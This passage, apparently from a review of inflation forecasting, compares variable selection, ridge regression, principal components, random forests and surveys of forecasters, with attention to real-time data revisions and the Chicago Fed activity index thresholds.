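The theory covers vector autoregressions, in which every series depends on past values of all the others. For the inflation test, Cubadda and colleagues used a single equation with four lags of inflation and the current values of the other series, drawn from 121 series in FRED-MD. The table gives the MSE for the CPI relative to a one-lag autoregression, calculated from their rounded RMSE ratios. The adaptive LASSO uses the ordinary LASSO for its initial estimates.

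| Test period | Months ahead | Broken adaptive ridge | LASSO | Adaptive LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 1990–2019 | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2020–2021 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| 2020–2021 | 12 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2022–2025 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2022–2025 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Before the pandemic, broken adaptive ridge gave the most accurate one-month-ahead forecasts. It was also the only method left after a statistical test that eliminates less accurate ones, but Cubadda and colleagues ran the test at a 50% confidence level, so the result could still be due to luck. The ranking changed in each later period, although 2020–2021 covers only 24 months. The LASSO's heavier shrinkage may have helped in those two years, since large coefficients can cause large forecast errors when the data take extreme values.

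At twelve months, none of the methods beat the benchmark forecast, which uses one lag of inflation, by more than 4%, and before 2020 all of them did slightly worse than it. These forecasts are for inflation in a single month a year away, which is mostly noise, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would forecast average inflation over the year. Some of the one-month gains may come from past inflation rather than other economic data, because the selection methods could use four lags of inflation and the benchmark only one.

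### What a selected list can tell

When two series are close substitutes, small chance differences in the data decide which one the LASSO selects. Suppose two series have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and covariances with the target of 0.50 and 0.47. With a penalty of 0.10, the LASSO gives the first a coefficient of 0.40. The second series then has a covariance of 0.47 − 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.09, with the unexplained part of the target. This is below the penalty, so the LASSO drops the second series. If the covariances were swapped, it would keep only the second.

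If the two series were equally good predictors, a gap of at least 0.03 would appear by chance in nearly half of samples of 60 observations. The forecasts would hardly differ, but an economist reading the selected list might conclude that only one of the series matters.

Different methods can select very different series from the same data. In the boosting paper, which used 212 quarters of data, boosting selected the real money supply and the three-month Treasury bill rate. The LASSO selected an index of job advertisements and two measures of company balance sheets, and SCAD selected 28 series. Even boosting's short list is hard to interpret. The real money supply is money divided by the CPI, so its growth falls when inflation rises, and it may have been a proxy for past inflation, which the equation left out.

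Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri raised a more general objection in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). The LASSO tends to return a sparse model, in which only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, whether or not only a few predictors matter. They instead used a Bayesian model that estimates from the data both the share of predictors that belong in the equation and how strongly to shrink their coefficients. Across six data sets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics, the evidence seldom favoured one short list of predictors. Many different combinations were usually about equally plausible, and forecasts that averaged over them did better than those relying on one.

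Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2021). A Bayesian model needs a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about how large the coefficients are likely to be. Fava and Lopes found that changing the prior changed the apparent degree of sparsity. The original finding may therefore depend partly on its assumptions, as the LASSO's short lists do. The reply does not show that economic data are sparse, and Giannone and colleagues' US macroeconomic example concerned industrial production, so neither paper settles the question for inflation.

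Which series the LASSO selects may not matter much for forecasting. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, compared forecasts under two priors, one corresponding to ridge regression and the other to the LASSO. Both sets were highly correlated with forecasts from principal components, as one would expect if many series measure the same thing. In the earlier example of equally noisy series, the average of five has a reliability of 0.83 and the average of a hundred has 0.99. If the factor explains 20% of the variation in future inflation, the average of five explains 17%. A method that selected only those five would forecast nearly as well as the full index, even though the other 95 series were just as relevant.

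This weakens the Brazilian argument against the Phillips curve. The LASSO may have left out unemployment and production because other series contained the same information, or because each measure was too noisy to be selected on its own. A better test would be to remove all the activity series together and check whether the forecasts get worse.

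## Revised data, late data and forecasts made in real time

Most of the tests described so far used revised figures. A vintage is the data as they stood on a given day, and a test that uses the vintage available at each forecast date comes closest to what a forecaster could have done.

### Four kinds of hindsight

The best-known problem is that agencies publish early estimates of output, sales and jobs and may go on revising them for years. A composite helps because independent revisions partly cancel, and figures from the Chicago Fed suggest that this happens in its National Activity Index (CFNAI). In the first month after release, the median revision is 0.07 for the contribution from production and income, 0.03 for employment, and 0.02 for each of the other two categories. These add up to 0.14, but the median revision to the whole index is 0.09, close to the value of about 0.08 expected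 if revisions to the four categories were independent and normally distributed.

Later data can also enter through estimated trends, and combining series into a composite does little to prevent the resulting errors. If growth has slowed across the economy and nobody has noticed, the estimated trends in output, consumption and sales are all too high. Every series then shows too much slack, and so does their average. A composite of growth rates largely avoids this problem, but it measures activity rather than slack.

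Estimating weights on the full sample is less of a problem if they come from principal components, since the CFNAI's weights barely change from month to month. The problem is serious with supervised weights, because the researcher would be fitting them to the same inflation rates that the composite is then used to predict.

Finally, a researcher can choose series or thresholds after seeing how well they forecast. This problem is worse for composites because they involve more choices, such as which series to include, how to transform them and how many factors to keep. Five choices with two options each give 32 possible composites. Suppose none of them beats the benchmark in the long run, and their relative MSEs in a single test vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the 32 results were independent, the lowest would typically be about 0.79. Composites built from the same data give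 similar forecasts, so the apparent gain from luck is smaller in practice, though not zero.

Testing an indicator on data vintages, the figures as they stood at each forecast date, keeps later revisions out of the test. Re-estimating everything at each date, using only the data available then, also keeps later data from affecting the trends and weights. No test on past data can fully remove hindsight from the choice of series, because the researcher already knows what inflation did.

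### Output gaps as forecasters saw them

Orphanides and van Norden (2003), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, computed the US output gap by twelve methods, nine using output alone and three also using prices or interest rates. They repeated each calculation for every quarter with the output figures available at the time. They then used past inflation and the gap to forecast CPI inflation over the next four quarters, for 1969 to 1998.

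The table gives results for five of the gaps and for an equation that uses growth in nominal output (output before adjusting for inflation) instead of a gap. The figures are MSEs relative to an autoregression, calculated from the published RMSE ratios. The "fit" column shows how well each equation explains inflation in the years used to estimate it.

| Measure | Fit, final data | Forecast, final data | Forecast, real-time data | Forecast, real-time data, 1984–98 only |
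|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic trend | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| Harvey–Jaeger model | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 1.49 |
| Kuttner model, with prices | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gerlach–Smets model, with prices | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Growth in nominal output | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1.05 |

All twelve gaps seemed useful after the fact, and eleven improved the fit significantly. In real time, six of the twelve made the forecasts worse than the autoregression's, and none improved them significantly over the whole period. Nominal output growth did better than every gap, but its advantage came entirely from the years before 1984.

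Real-time estimates of the output gap were often badly wrong. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the first estimate had the opposite sign to the final one in 38% of quarters. Early in 1969, for example, the real-time estimates indicated that output had been below trend for two years, whereas the final estimates put it above trend in the previous year. A forecaster using the real-time estimates would have expected inflation to ease, when the final ones pointed to rising inflation.

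Orphanides and van Norden blame the poor forecasts mainly on an unstable relation between the output gap and inflation, rather than on revisions. They repeated the out-of-sample test with final gaps, which no forecaster had at the time, and the results were no better overall. For six of the eleven gaps they list, the real-time version forecast more accurately. Revision changed the sign of the Harvey–Jaeger gap in only 7% of quarters, yet its MSE after 1983 was 49% above the autoregression's. A composite can reduce errors in measuring slack, but its forecasts would still depend on the same unstable relation.

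The results also depend on the equation. When they required the gap to affect the change in inflation, as Stock and Watson do, two gaps significantly beat the autoregression after 1983, with MSEs 21% and 26% lower. But their simulations show that their significance test gives a false positive up to 18% of the time in that period, instead of the intended 5%. At that rate, about two of the twelve gaps would pass the test by chance.

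### Factors from real-time data

Factors drawn from many series seem less sensitive to revisions. Bernanke and Boivin (2003), in *Monetary policy in a data-rich environment*, compared three data sets: 78 US series as first available to forecasters, the same 78 after revision, and Stock and Watson's 215 revised series. For every month from January 1970 to December 1998, they estimated three factors and forecast six and twelve months ahead. They always took past values of the target from the real-time data, so any difference in accuracy comes from the factors. The table gives MSEs relative to an autoregression, with the six-month figure first.

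| Data for the factors | CPI inflation | Industrial production | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 series, real-time | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.80 |
| 78 series, revised | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.78 |
| 215 series, revised | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.55 |

Using revised data instead of real-time data hardly changed the results. This is good evidence that revisions matter little when forecasting unemployment, since the factors reduced the mean squared error by 14% to 20% in real time. The evidence is much weaker for inflation, because the 78 series hardly improved those forecasts, so there was little improvement for revisions to affect.

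The 25% gain for inflation comes from the 215 series, which Bernanke and Boivin could test only in revised form. The real-time data had fewer series on employment, hours, sales, housing starts, inventories and orders, which make up much of an activity index such as the CFNAI. The real-time data also included many series that agencies rarely or never revise, such as interest rates, stock prices and parts of the CPI. The test therefore doesn't show that a composite of activity series would forecast inflation as well in real time as with revised data.

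Bernanke and Boivin also compared their forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff for 1981 to 1995. For CPI inflation in the next quarter, a real-time forecast from factors and a few other variables had an RMSE of 2.64 percentage points, against 2.77 for the staff. The staff forecasts were better for the following three quarters. Averaging the two reduced the next-quarter RMSE to 2.52 but did not clearly improve forecasts further ahead.

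### Finding slack behind noisy inflation

A forecaster can avoid most revisions by choosing a measure that agencies hardly revise. Kishor and Koenig (2022), in *Finding a Role for Slack in Real-Time Inflation Forecasting*, concluded that slack does improve real-time forecasts if the forecaster first removes the noise from inflation. Their earlier working paper, *The Roles of Inflation Expectations, Core Inflation, and Slack*, contains detailed figures.

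Their main measure of slack is the current unemployment rate minus its lowest value in the latest twelve quarters. It needs no trend estimate, so it avoids the main weakness of the output gaps above. They use three inflation series and two surveys of long-run expectations to split inflation into a trend, a cycle and noise. They forecast the trend and the cycle separately, and slack affects only the cycle.

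They also model revisions to inflation itself. An ordinary equation is fitted mostly to heavily revised data, but the forecaster has to put first estimates into it. Suppose the latest inflation figure is 3% when earlier data pointed to 2%, and revisions have usually removed half of such surprises. The forecaster should then use 2.5%.

The next table shows MSEs for average PCE inflation over the following four quarters, relative to an autoregression. The forecasts begin in 2002 and the last outcome is for early 2015.

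| Inflation data in the equation | Without slack | With slack |
|---|---|---|
| Headline PCE | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| PCE without food and energy | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Filtered, revisions ignored | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Filtered, revisions modelled | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Adding slack nearly doubled the MSE of an ordinary equation but cut about 5% from the MSE of the filtered equation with modelled revisions. Most of the 14% gain over the autoregression therefore comes from the treatment of inflation data. The test covers only one deep recession and doesn't include Atkeson and Ohanian's rule.

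The model still relies on some hindsight because it assumes that the inflation trend began to behave differently after 1997. Kishor and Koenig argue that an analyst would have known this by 2002, and moving that date by a year doesn't change their results. The evidence supports using slack to forecast inflation in real time, but it comes from a single proxy for slack and doesn't show that a composite would help.

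### Missing months

Some of the series in a composite arrive late, which is a practical disadvantage compared with the unemployment rate. When the Chicago Fed (2021) calculated the index for July 2021, it had July figures for 51 of the 85 series and estimated the other 34.

The Chicago Fed fills in most missing values by forecasting each series from its own past. Some figures appear in current dollars before the inflation-adjusted versions do. Since April 2020, the Chicago Fed has divided these current-dollar figures by a price index to estimate the adjusted ones early. In its tests, these estimates were usually closer to the eventual data than forecasts were.

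Filling in late data by forecasting each series from its own past works badly at turning points. For example, a composite might give equal weight to ten standardised series that were all at their average of zero last month. This month all ten fall to −2, but only seven have been published. Forecasts from past values put the other three near zero, so the composite starts at about −1.4 and drops to −2 when the late figures arrive. A factor model would use the seven published falls to estimate that the other three had probably fallen too. The Kalman filter does this automatically. The Chicago Fed switched to a method of this general kind for its May 2020 release but returned to forecasts from past values a month later.

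The index therefore changes as late data replace estimates and agencies correct earlier figures. The median revision is 0.09 in each of the first two months after release, 0.04 in the third and 0.02 after that. The contribution from sales, orders and inventories changes most in the second month, probably because several of those series arrive especially late.

The Chicago Fed revised its index for May 2022 more than usual. *Index Suggests Economic Growth Declined in May* (2022), published in June, gave a May figure of +0.01. A month later, *Index Points to Steady Economic Growth in June* (2022) lowered that figure to −0.19 and the three-month average for May from +0.20 to +0.09.

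In a linear forecasting equation, a revision like this has little effect on the forecast. If each point of the index moves the inflation forecast by 0.3 percentage points, a revision of 0.20 points moves it by 0.06 percentage points.

The Chicago Fed (2010) also tested the index against single series using the figures available at the time. It forecast the change in core PCE inflation in the current quarter and compared this with a forecast of no change from the previous quarter. The three-month average of the CFNAI had a relative MSE of 0.90 in 2001–03 and 0.91 in 2004–09. The unemployment rate did slightly better in both periods, at 0.87 and 0.86. In 2004–09, all seven single indicators had lower errors than the index, and a survey of purchasing managers was best at 0.82.

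These differences aren't statistically significant and the test covers only nine years, but the composite had no visible advantage over single proxies in forecasting inflation. It did much better at forecasting GDP growth, where only capacity utilisation beat it in the later period. The benchmark is again weak, so the test doesn't show whether any of these indicators would beat a good forecast from past inflation.

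### The threshold for rising inflation

Revisions matter more for a rule that depends on a threshold. The Chicago Fed, for example, treats a three-month average above +0.70 more than two years into an expansion as a signal of a sustained rise in inflation, and a reading above +1.00 as a stronger signal. It counts a rise as sustained if 12-month core inflation, measured by either the CPI or the PCE index, has risen at least 0.75 percentage points from its low. The other measure must also be rising, and both must be above 2%.

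It identifies six such episodes since 1967. The average rose above +0.70 before or early in each one. But the Chicago Fed found the thresholds with hindsight, using revised data and an index computed from the full sample. It advises caution in using them in real time. The first five episodes are also a very small sample for choosing both a threshold and a waiting period.

Between 2001 and 2009, the average as first published passed +0.70 only twice, for May 2004 and December 2005. The Chicago Fed notes that the May 2004 reading came just before a sustained rise in inflation and the December 2005 reading came in the middle of it. Later revisions took the May 2004 figure below +0.70, so someone testing the rule on revised data would miss a well-timed signal that forecasters had at the time. In the 1990s, the average passed +0.70 several times without a sustained rise in inflation.

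The rule failed in the largest rise in inflation since the early 1980s. The last US recession ended in April 2020, so the rule could not apply until the May 2022 reading, which the Chicago Fed published in June 2022. The Chicago Fed dates the start of the inflation episode to April 2021. Even if the May 2022 reading had been above +0.70, the signal would have come more than a year late, when inflation was close to its mid-2022 peak.

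The actual reading was only +0.20, and the next was −0.04. The average had also been below the threshold in the two months before the rule could apply, at +0.57 for March (Chicago Fed, *Index Points to a Slight Decrease in Economic Growth in March*, 2022) and +0.48 for April (investingLive, *Chicago Fed's April national activity index rose 0.47 from a revised 0.36*, 2022). Twelve-month CPI inflation was still 8.2% in September 2022 (Ball, Leigh and Mishra, 2022).

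Dropping the two-year condition would not have helped much. In the figures published in 2021, the rebound from the shutdown pushed the average above +4 in July 2020, nine months before the episode began. In May 2021, a month after the episode began, the average was also above the threshold, at about +0.80. That was almost entirely due to March, when the index jumped to about +2.3 from −1.67 in February. By June 2021 the average was back near zero, although inflation kept rising for another year.

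## Other ways to forecast from the same series

With a composite, the forecaster merges the series before relating them to inflation, so housing starts and factory orders can't have separate effects on the forecast. It might be better to merge later or not at all. A forecaster can instead average the forecasts from many small equations, shrink the coefficients of one large equation, or use a random forest. Surveys of professional forecasters, who watch the same series, are another alternative.

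### Averaging forecasts instead of series

The simplest way to combine forecasts from separate one-series equations is to take their mean. Leroux and colleagues also tried the median, a trimmed mean that leaves out the most extreme forecasts, and a mean with weights inversely proportional to past MSE, so that an equation with an MSE of 1 gets twice the weight of one with an MSE of 2. The inversely weighted mean was one of the two best methods for industrial production and employment, but none of the averages forecast changes in inflation as well as the ARMA(1,1).

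In Stock and Watson's 1999 test, averaging forecasts worked less well than averaging the series, and noise in the series may explain why. Take the earlier example of ten series with a common factor and equal amounts of independent noise. Suppose the change in inflation responds to the factor with a coefficient of $b$. An equation with one series has a slope of only $b/2$, because half the series' variance is noise. The average of the ten forecasts and the best forecast from the average series $\bar x_t$ are then

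$$\frac{b}{2}\,\bar x_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10}{11}\,b\,\bar x_t$$

Most of the noise has cancelled in $\bar x_t$, but the averaged forecast still responds to it as weakly as a single-series forecast responds to its one noisy series. In that example, a single series explained 10% of the variation in future changes in inflation and the composite explained 18%. The averaged forecast explains 14.5%, and adding more series cannot raise this above 15%.

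This caution becomes an advantage if the relation weakens. Suppose $b$ falls by half after the forecaster estimates the equations. The composite forecast then overreacts so much that it does no better than ignoring the series. The averaged forecast happens to have about the right slope and captures 90% of what is still predictable. This may explain why the index's lead over the averaged forecast for the CPI disappeared after 1983.

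Complete subset regression is a compromise between giving each series its own equation and putting them all in one. It regresses inflation on every possible group of, say, four series and averages the forecasts. With 20 candidate series, there are 4,845 such groups. In *Real-time inflation forecasting with high-dimensional models*, Garcia, Medeiros and Vasconcelos (2017) found that this method and shrinkage both forecast Brazilian inflation very well in real time.

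### Shrinking one large equation

Ridge regression puts all the series into one equation and penalises large coefficients. It minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_i\beta_i x_{it}\Big)^2+\nu\sum_i\beta_i^2$$

where $y_t$ is the future change in inflation and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stock and Watson's version of ridge in 1999 combined forecasts and pulled their weights towards equality. This one works on the series themselves and pulls their coefficients towards zero.

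The same method has a Bayesian interpretation. Before looking at the data, the forecaster assumes each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\beta^2$. If the errors in the equation are also normal, with variance $\sigma_u^2$, the most probable coefficients given the data are the ridge coefficients with $\nu=\sigma_u^2/\sigma_\beta^2$. A forecaster who expects coefficients close to zero, or large errors, therefore uses a larger penalty.

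Ridge looks very different from a principal component forecast, but the two are closely related. Any set of series can be rewritten as its principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, and doing so leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged. Ridge can therefore choose the coefficient $\gamma_k$ on each component separately. If component $k$ has variance $d_k$ and a least-squares coefficient of $a_k$, ridge minimises

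$$T d_k(\gamma_k-a_k)^2+\nu\gamma_k^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \gamma_k=\frac{d_k}{d_k+\nu/T}\,a_k$$

The penalty shrinks the coefficients of large-variance components only slightly and those of small-variance components nearly to zero. A small-variance component needs a large coefficient to move the forecast noticeably, and the penalty grows with the size of the coefficient.

If two series have a correlation of 0.9, the component proportional to their sum has a variance of 1.9 and the component proportional to their difference has a variance of 0.1. If $\nu/T$ is 0.5, ridge keeps 79% of the coefficient on the sum and 17% of the coefficient on the difference, so it comes close to averaging the two series even though the method doesn't impose averaging.

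A principal component forecast keeps the coefficients on the first few components in full and drops the rest. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients progressively more for later components, so it depends less on a choice of how many components to keep. But both methods can lose useful information if inflation depends on a minor component, because the first drops it and ridge shrinks its coefficient heavily.

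De Mol and colleagues compared the methods by using 131 US series to forecast twelve-month CPI inflation a year ahead, re-estimating each model on the latest ten years of data. Their benchmark was a random walk with drift, which predicts that inflation will change by its recent average amount and is close to Atkeson and Ohanian's rule. The table gives MSEs relative to this benchmark.

| Method | 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
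|---|---|---|---|
| One principal component | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Three principal components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| Ten principal components | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| Ridge, $\nu=143$ | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Ridge, $\nu=528$ | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Ridge, $\nu=3{,}532$ | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| LASSO, five series | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

A ten-year window leaves 108 observations for a forecast twelve months ahead, so $\nu/T$ is about 4.9 when $\nu$ is 528. A component with a variance of about 20, or 15% of the total, would keep 80% of its coefficient, while one with a variance of 0.5 would keep 9%. Ridge regression therefore relies mostly on the largest components, which helps explain why these forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasts from ten principal components.

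All the methods did very well before 1985 and poorly afterwards. In the later period only heavy ridge penalties beat the benchmark, by 5% at most, and they did so by giving the series little weight. A forecaster in 1985 would have had no reason to choose them, because penalties of about 300 to 500 had worked best until then. Those penalties had relative MSEs of 1.19 and 1.11 in the later years. Over the whole period, a single principal component did about as well as anything else, so combining the series before forecasting lost little accuracy here.

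In theory, ridge handles noise that is correlated across series better than principal components does. De Mol and colleagues prove that ridge forecasts approach the best linear forecast from the series however the noise is correlated, provided that most series are informative and the penalty grows with the number of series. But when the correlation is weak, ridge forecasts approach it more slowly than principal component forecasts do.

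### How a random forest works

In ridge regression, a one-point rise in a series still changes the forecast by the same amount every time. A regression tree allows the effect to vary. It divides past months into groups with similar economic conditions, and its forecast is the average inflation that followed the months in the group matching current conditions.

Suppose there were 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 vacancies per unemployed person in four past periods, and inflation then rose by 0, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. Predicting the overall mean of 0.6 each time gives a sum of squared errors of 1.04. The tree tries every cutoff for the ratio. Separating the first period from the other three reduces the sum to 0.56, but splitting the periods into two pairs reduces it to 0.04, so the tree splits there. It then predicts a rise of 0.1 points when the ratio is low and 1.1 when it is high. With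 more data, it would split each group again, perhaps by oil prices in one and by housing starts in the other.

A single tree is unstable because a few unusual months can change an early split and everything below it. A random forest averages many trees:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive months at random from the past data, with repetition, to make a new sample.
2. Grow a tree on that sample, allowing each split to use only a random selection of the series.
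3. Repeat this several hundred times and average the trees' forecasts.

The random selection makes the trees differ. Without it, most trees would split first on the same strong predictor, their errors would be highly correlated, and averaging their forecasts would reduce the error only slightly.

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, found that the random forest was the best of many methods for forecasting US inflation. Their 2019 working paper describes the test. They used four lags each of 122 FRED-MD series, four principal components and inflation, for a total of 508 predictors. They grew 500 trees, let each split choose from a third of the predictors, and stopped splitting at about five observations per group. They forecast 312 months, from January 1990 to December 2015.

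The machine-learning methods reduced the MSE by up to 30% compared with univariate benchmarks, which were a random walk, an autoregression and the UC-SV model. The random walk was the weak latest-month version for inflation in a single month, and Atkeson and Ohanian's rule for inflation over a whole year. That rule and UC-SV were more competitive for whole-year inflation, but the machine-learning methods still did better. They also did better in a test with real-time data for 2001–2015.

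Part of the forest's advantage over the random walk and UC-SV may come from the period, because inflation after 1990 tended to return to a stable level and neither model allows for that. But the forest also forecast more accurately than an autoregression, which does allow for it.

Medeiros and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of choosing good predictors from the effect of nonlinearity. They ran ordinary regressions on the series the trees selected, and grew forests on the series the adaptive LASSO selected. Both hybrids beat the full forest one month ahead, but neither did at longer horizons, where the forest's accuracy apparently depended on both its own choice of series and its nonlinear form.

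The forest made little use of the four principal components among its predictors. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that factors merge the data too much. This is the most direct evidence against merging the series before forecasting, but it is not strong evidence for activity data. The forest relied heavily on detailed price indexes and on interest and exchange rates, as well as employment and housing.

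Results from other countries are less impressive. In *Proyección de la Inflación en Chile con Métodos de Machine Learning*, Leal, Molina and Zilberman applied the same kinds of method to Chile and found no consistent gain over simple univariate forecasts. In many cases an autoregression, or just the mean or median of past inflation, was best.

### Random forests and the inflation surge

The original US test ended in 2015, so it did not include the inflation surge of 2021–23. Large surges are difficult for a random forest to predict because every forecast is an average of past inflation rates. If inflation never exceeded 5% in the estimation sample, the forest can't predict 6%, however extreme the activity data become. A linear equation can predict 6%, but it may also do so when inflation is not about to rise that high. Extending the sample back to the 1970s adds higher inflation rates, but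 the forest will use them in its forecast only if it groups current conditions with those years.

*Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest* (Beck and Wolf, 2025) gives the trees in a forest unequal weights, some of them negative, and finds that this consistently beats the standard forest, which weights them equally. A negative weight can help when forecast errors are strongly correlated. Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 4/3 and −1/3, because the worse forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, so subtracting part of it cancels some of the error. These weights give a mean squared error of 0.80, compared with 2.05 for equal weights. Good weights are harder to find for a forest, because the error variances and correlations of hundreds of trees must be estimated from limited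 data.

Beating the standard forest doesn't show that either version still outperformed univariate forecasts during the surge. The ranking of linear selection methods changed after 2019 in the test by Cubadda and colleagues, so a ranking from 1990–2015 may no longer hold.

### Surveys of forecasters

Surveys give forecasters a benchmark that requires no equation. *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2007) compares three surveys with univariate models, Phillips curves, and models based on interest rates. Economists answer the Livingston survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, while consumers answer the Michigan survey. The paper forecasts four US price indexes one year ahead, using data that end in 2002, with separate tests for the years after 1985 and after 1995.

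The surveys forecast inflation more accurately than the other methods, and even consumers were only slightly less accurate than professionals. One of the Phillips curves used a composite of 65 series on output, jobs, spending, housing, inventories and earnings. It mostly did no better than simpler Phillips curves and was never more accurate than the surveys. It also had an unfair advantage, because Ang and colleagues used revised data and weights estimated on the full sample, while the survey respondents knew only what was available at the time.

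Combining the surveys with other forecasts did not help much either. When Ang and colleagues estimated the weights from past performance, the surveys consistently received the most weight and the other methods very little. Adjusting the surveys for past bias made them less accurate.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 handbook chapter, also called *Forecasting Inflation*. They found that forecasts involving human judgement were very hard for statistical models to beat. A simple forecast that moved smoothly from a survey's estimate of current inflation to the survey's long-run forecast also did remarkably well.

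A survey median is a kind of averaged forecast. Many respondents probably use univariate models and Phillips curves, and they see the same published series that go into a composite. They also have information that affects an equation's forecasts only slowly. Suppose a central bank credibly lowers its inflation target and average inflation falls from 4% to 2%. A ten-year average would still be 3.8% after one year and 3% after five, but respondents can change their forecasts as soon as they hear the announcement. They can also take this month's petrol prices into account before the next CPI release.

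Surveys can miss breaks as well, as long-run professional forecasts did in the euro area in the 2010s.

*Pronóstico de inflación de corto plazo en Argentina con modelos Random Forest* (Forte, 2024) found that random forests forecast Argentine inflation for the current or next month about as accurately as the central bank's survey of analysts. They may be a useful substitute where such surveys are unavailable or late.

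### An index from the Federal Reserve's minutes

Forecasters can also add information that the usual series leave out. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, tested an index drawn from the minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The index measures disagreement that appears in the committee's discussion but not in its vote. Tsang and Yang built it by training a deep-learning model on the language of formal dissents and applying the model to the minutes.

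In the main study, which forecasts economic growth, the index reduced forecast losses by about 4%. Ortiz and Rodrigo repeated the test for core and headline PCE inflation over the next four quarters. They added the index to a ridge regression containing current inflation and 123 series from FRED-MD. They left the index unpenalised because a penalty strong enough to control 123 series would have shrunk its coefficient almost to zero.

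Each equation forecasts a set of percentiles of future inflation rather than a single number. The loss used to score these forecasts depends on the direction of the error. For the 30th percentile, the loss is 0.3 if actual inflation is one point above the forecast and 0.7 if it is one point below. The main comparisons average this loss over the 30th to 70th percentiles.

Ortiz and Rodrigo fixed the targets, benchmarks, penalty rule and main tests in advance. They set the penalties using forecasts for 1984–2007, then forecast 70 later periods, the last ending in early 2026. They sealed all 15,960 forecasts before comparing any with actual inflation. These steps prevented them from choosing the best specification after seeing the results, though the test still uses revised data.

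Their rule selected the heaviest available penalty for the middle of the distribution, so the 123 series had very little influence on the central inflation forecasts, even before the index was added to the equation.

The index did not improve the forecasts in any of the six main comparisons, including the two that added a survey of professional forecasters to the equation. It raised the central loss by 1.3% for core inflation and 0.7% for headline inflation. When the equation also included an index of financial conditions, the increases were 2.7% and 0.6%.

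In one of those survey comparisons, an early equation produced a forecast of 1,738 percentage points. The survey of core PCE inflation began only in 2007, so the first equations had almost no data for estimating its coefficient. Ortiz and Rodrigo kept that forecast in the results, as their rules required, and reported separately that the index still didn't help when they counted only forecasts made from 2010 onwards. Using the survey's forecast directly, as Ang and colleagues did, avoids having to estimate a coefficient.

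Ortiz and Rodrigo had also decided beforehand to report forecasts made in 2021–23 separately. In those twelve quarters the index reduced the central loss in all six comparisons, by 1.4% to 3.1%. They did not test this result for significance because the period was too short. All twelve forecasts also come from the same inflation episode.
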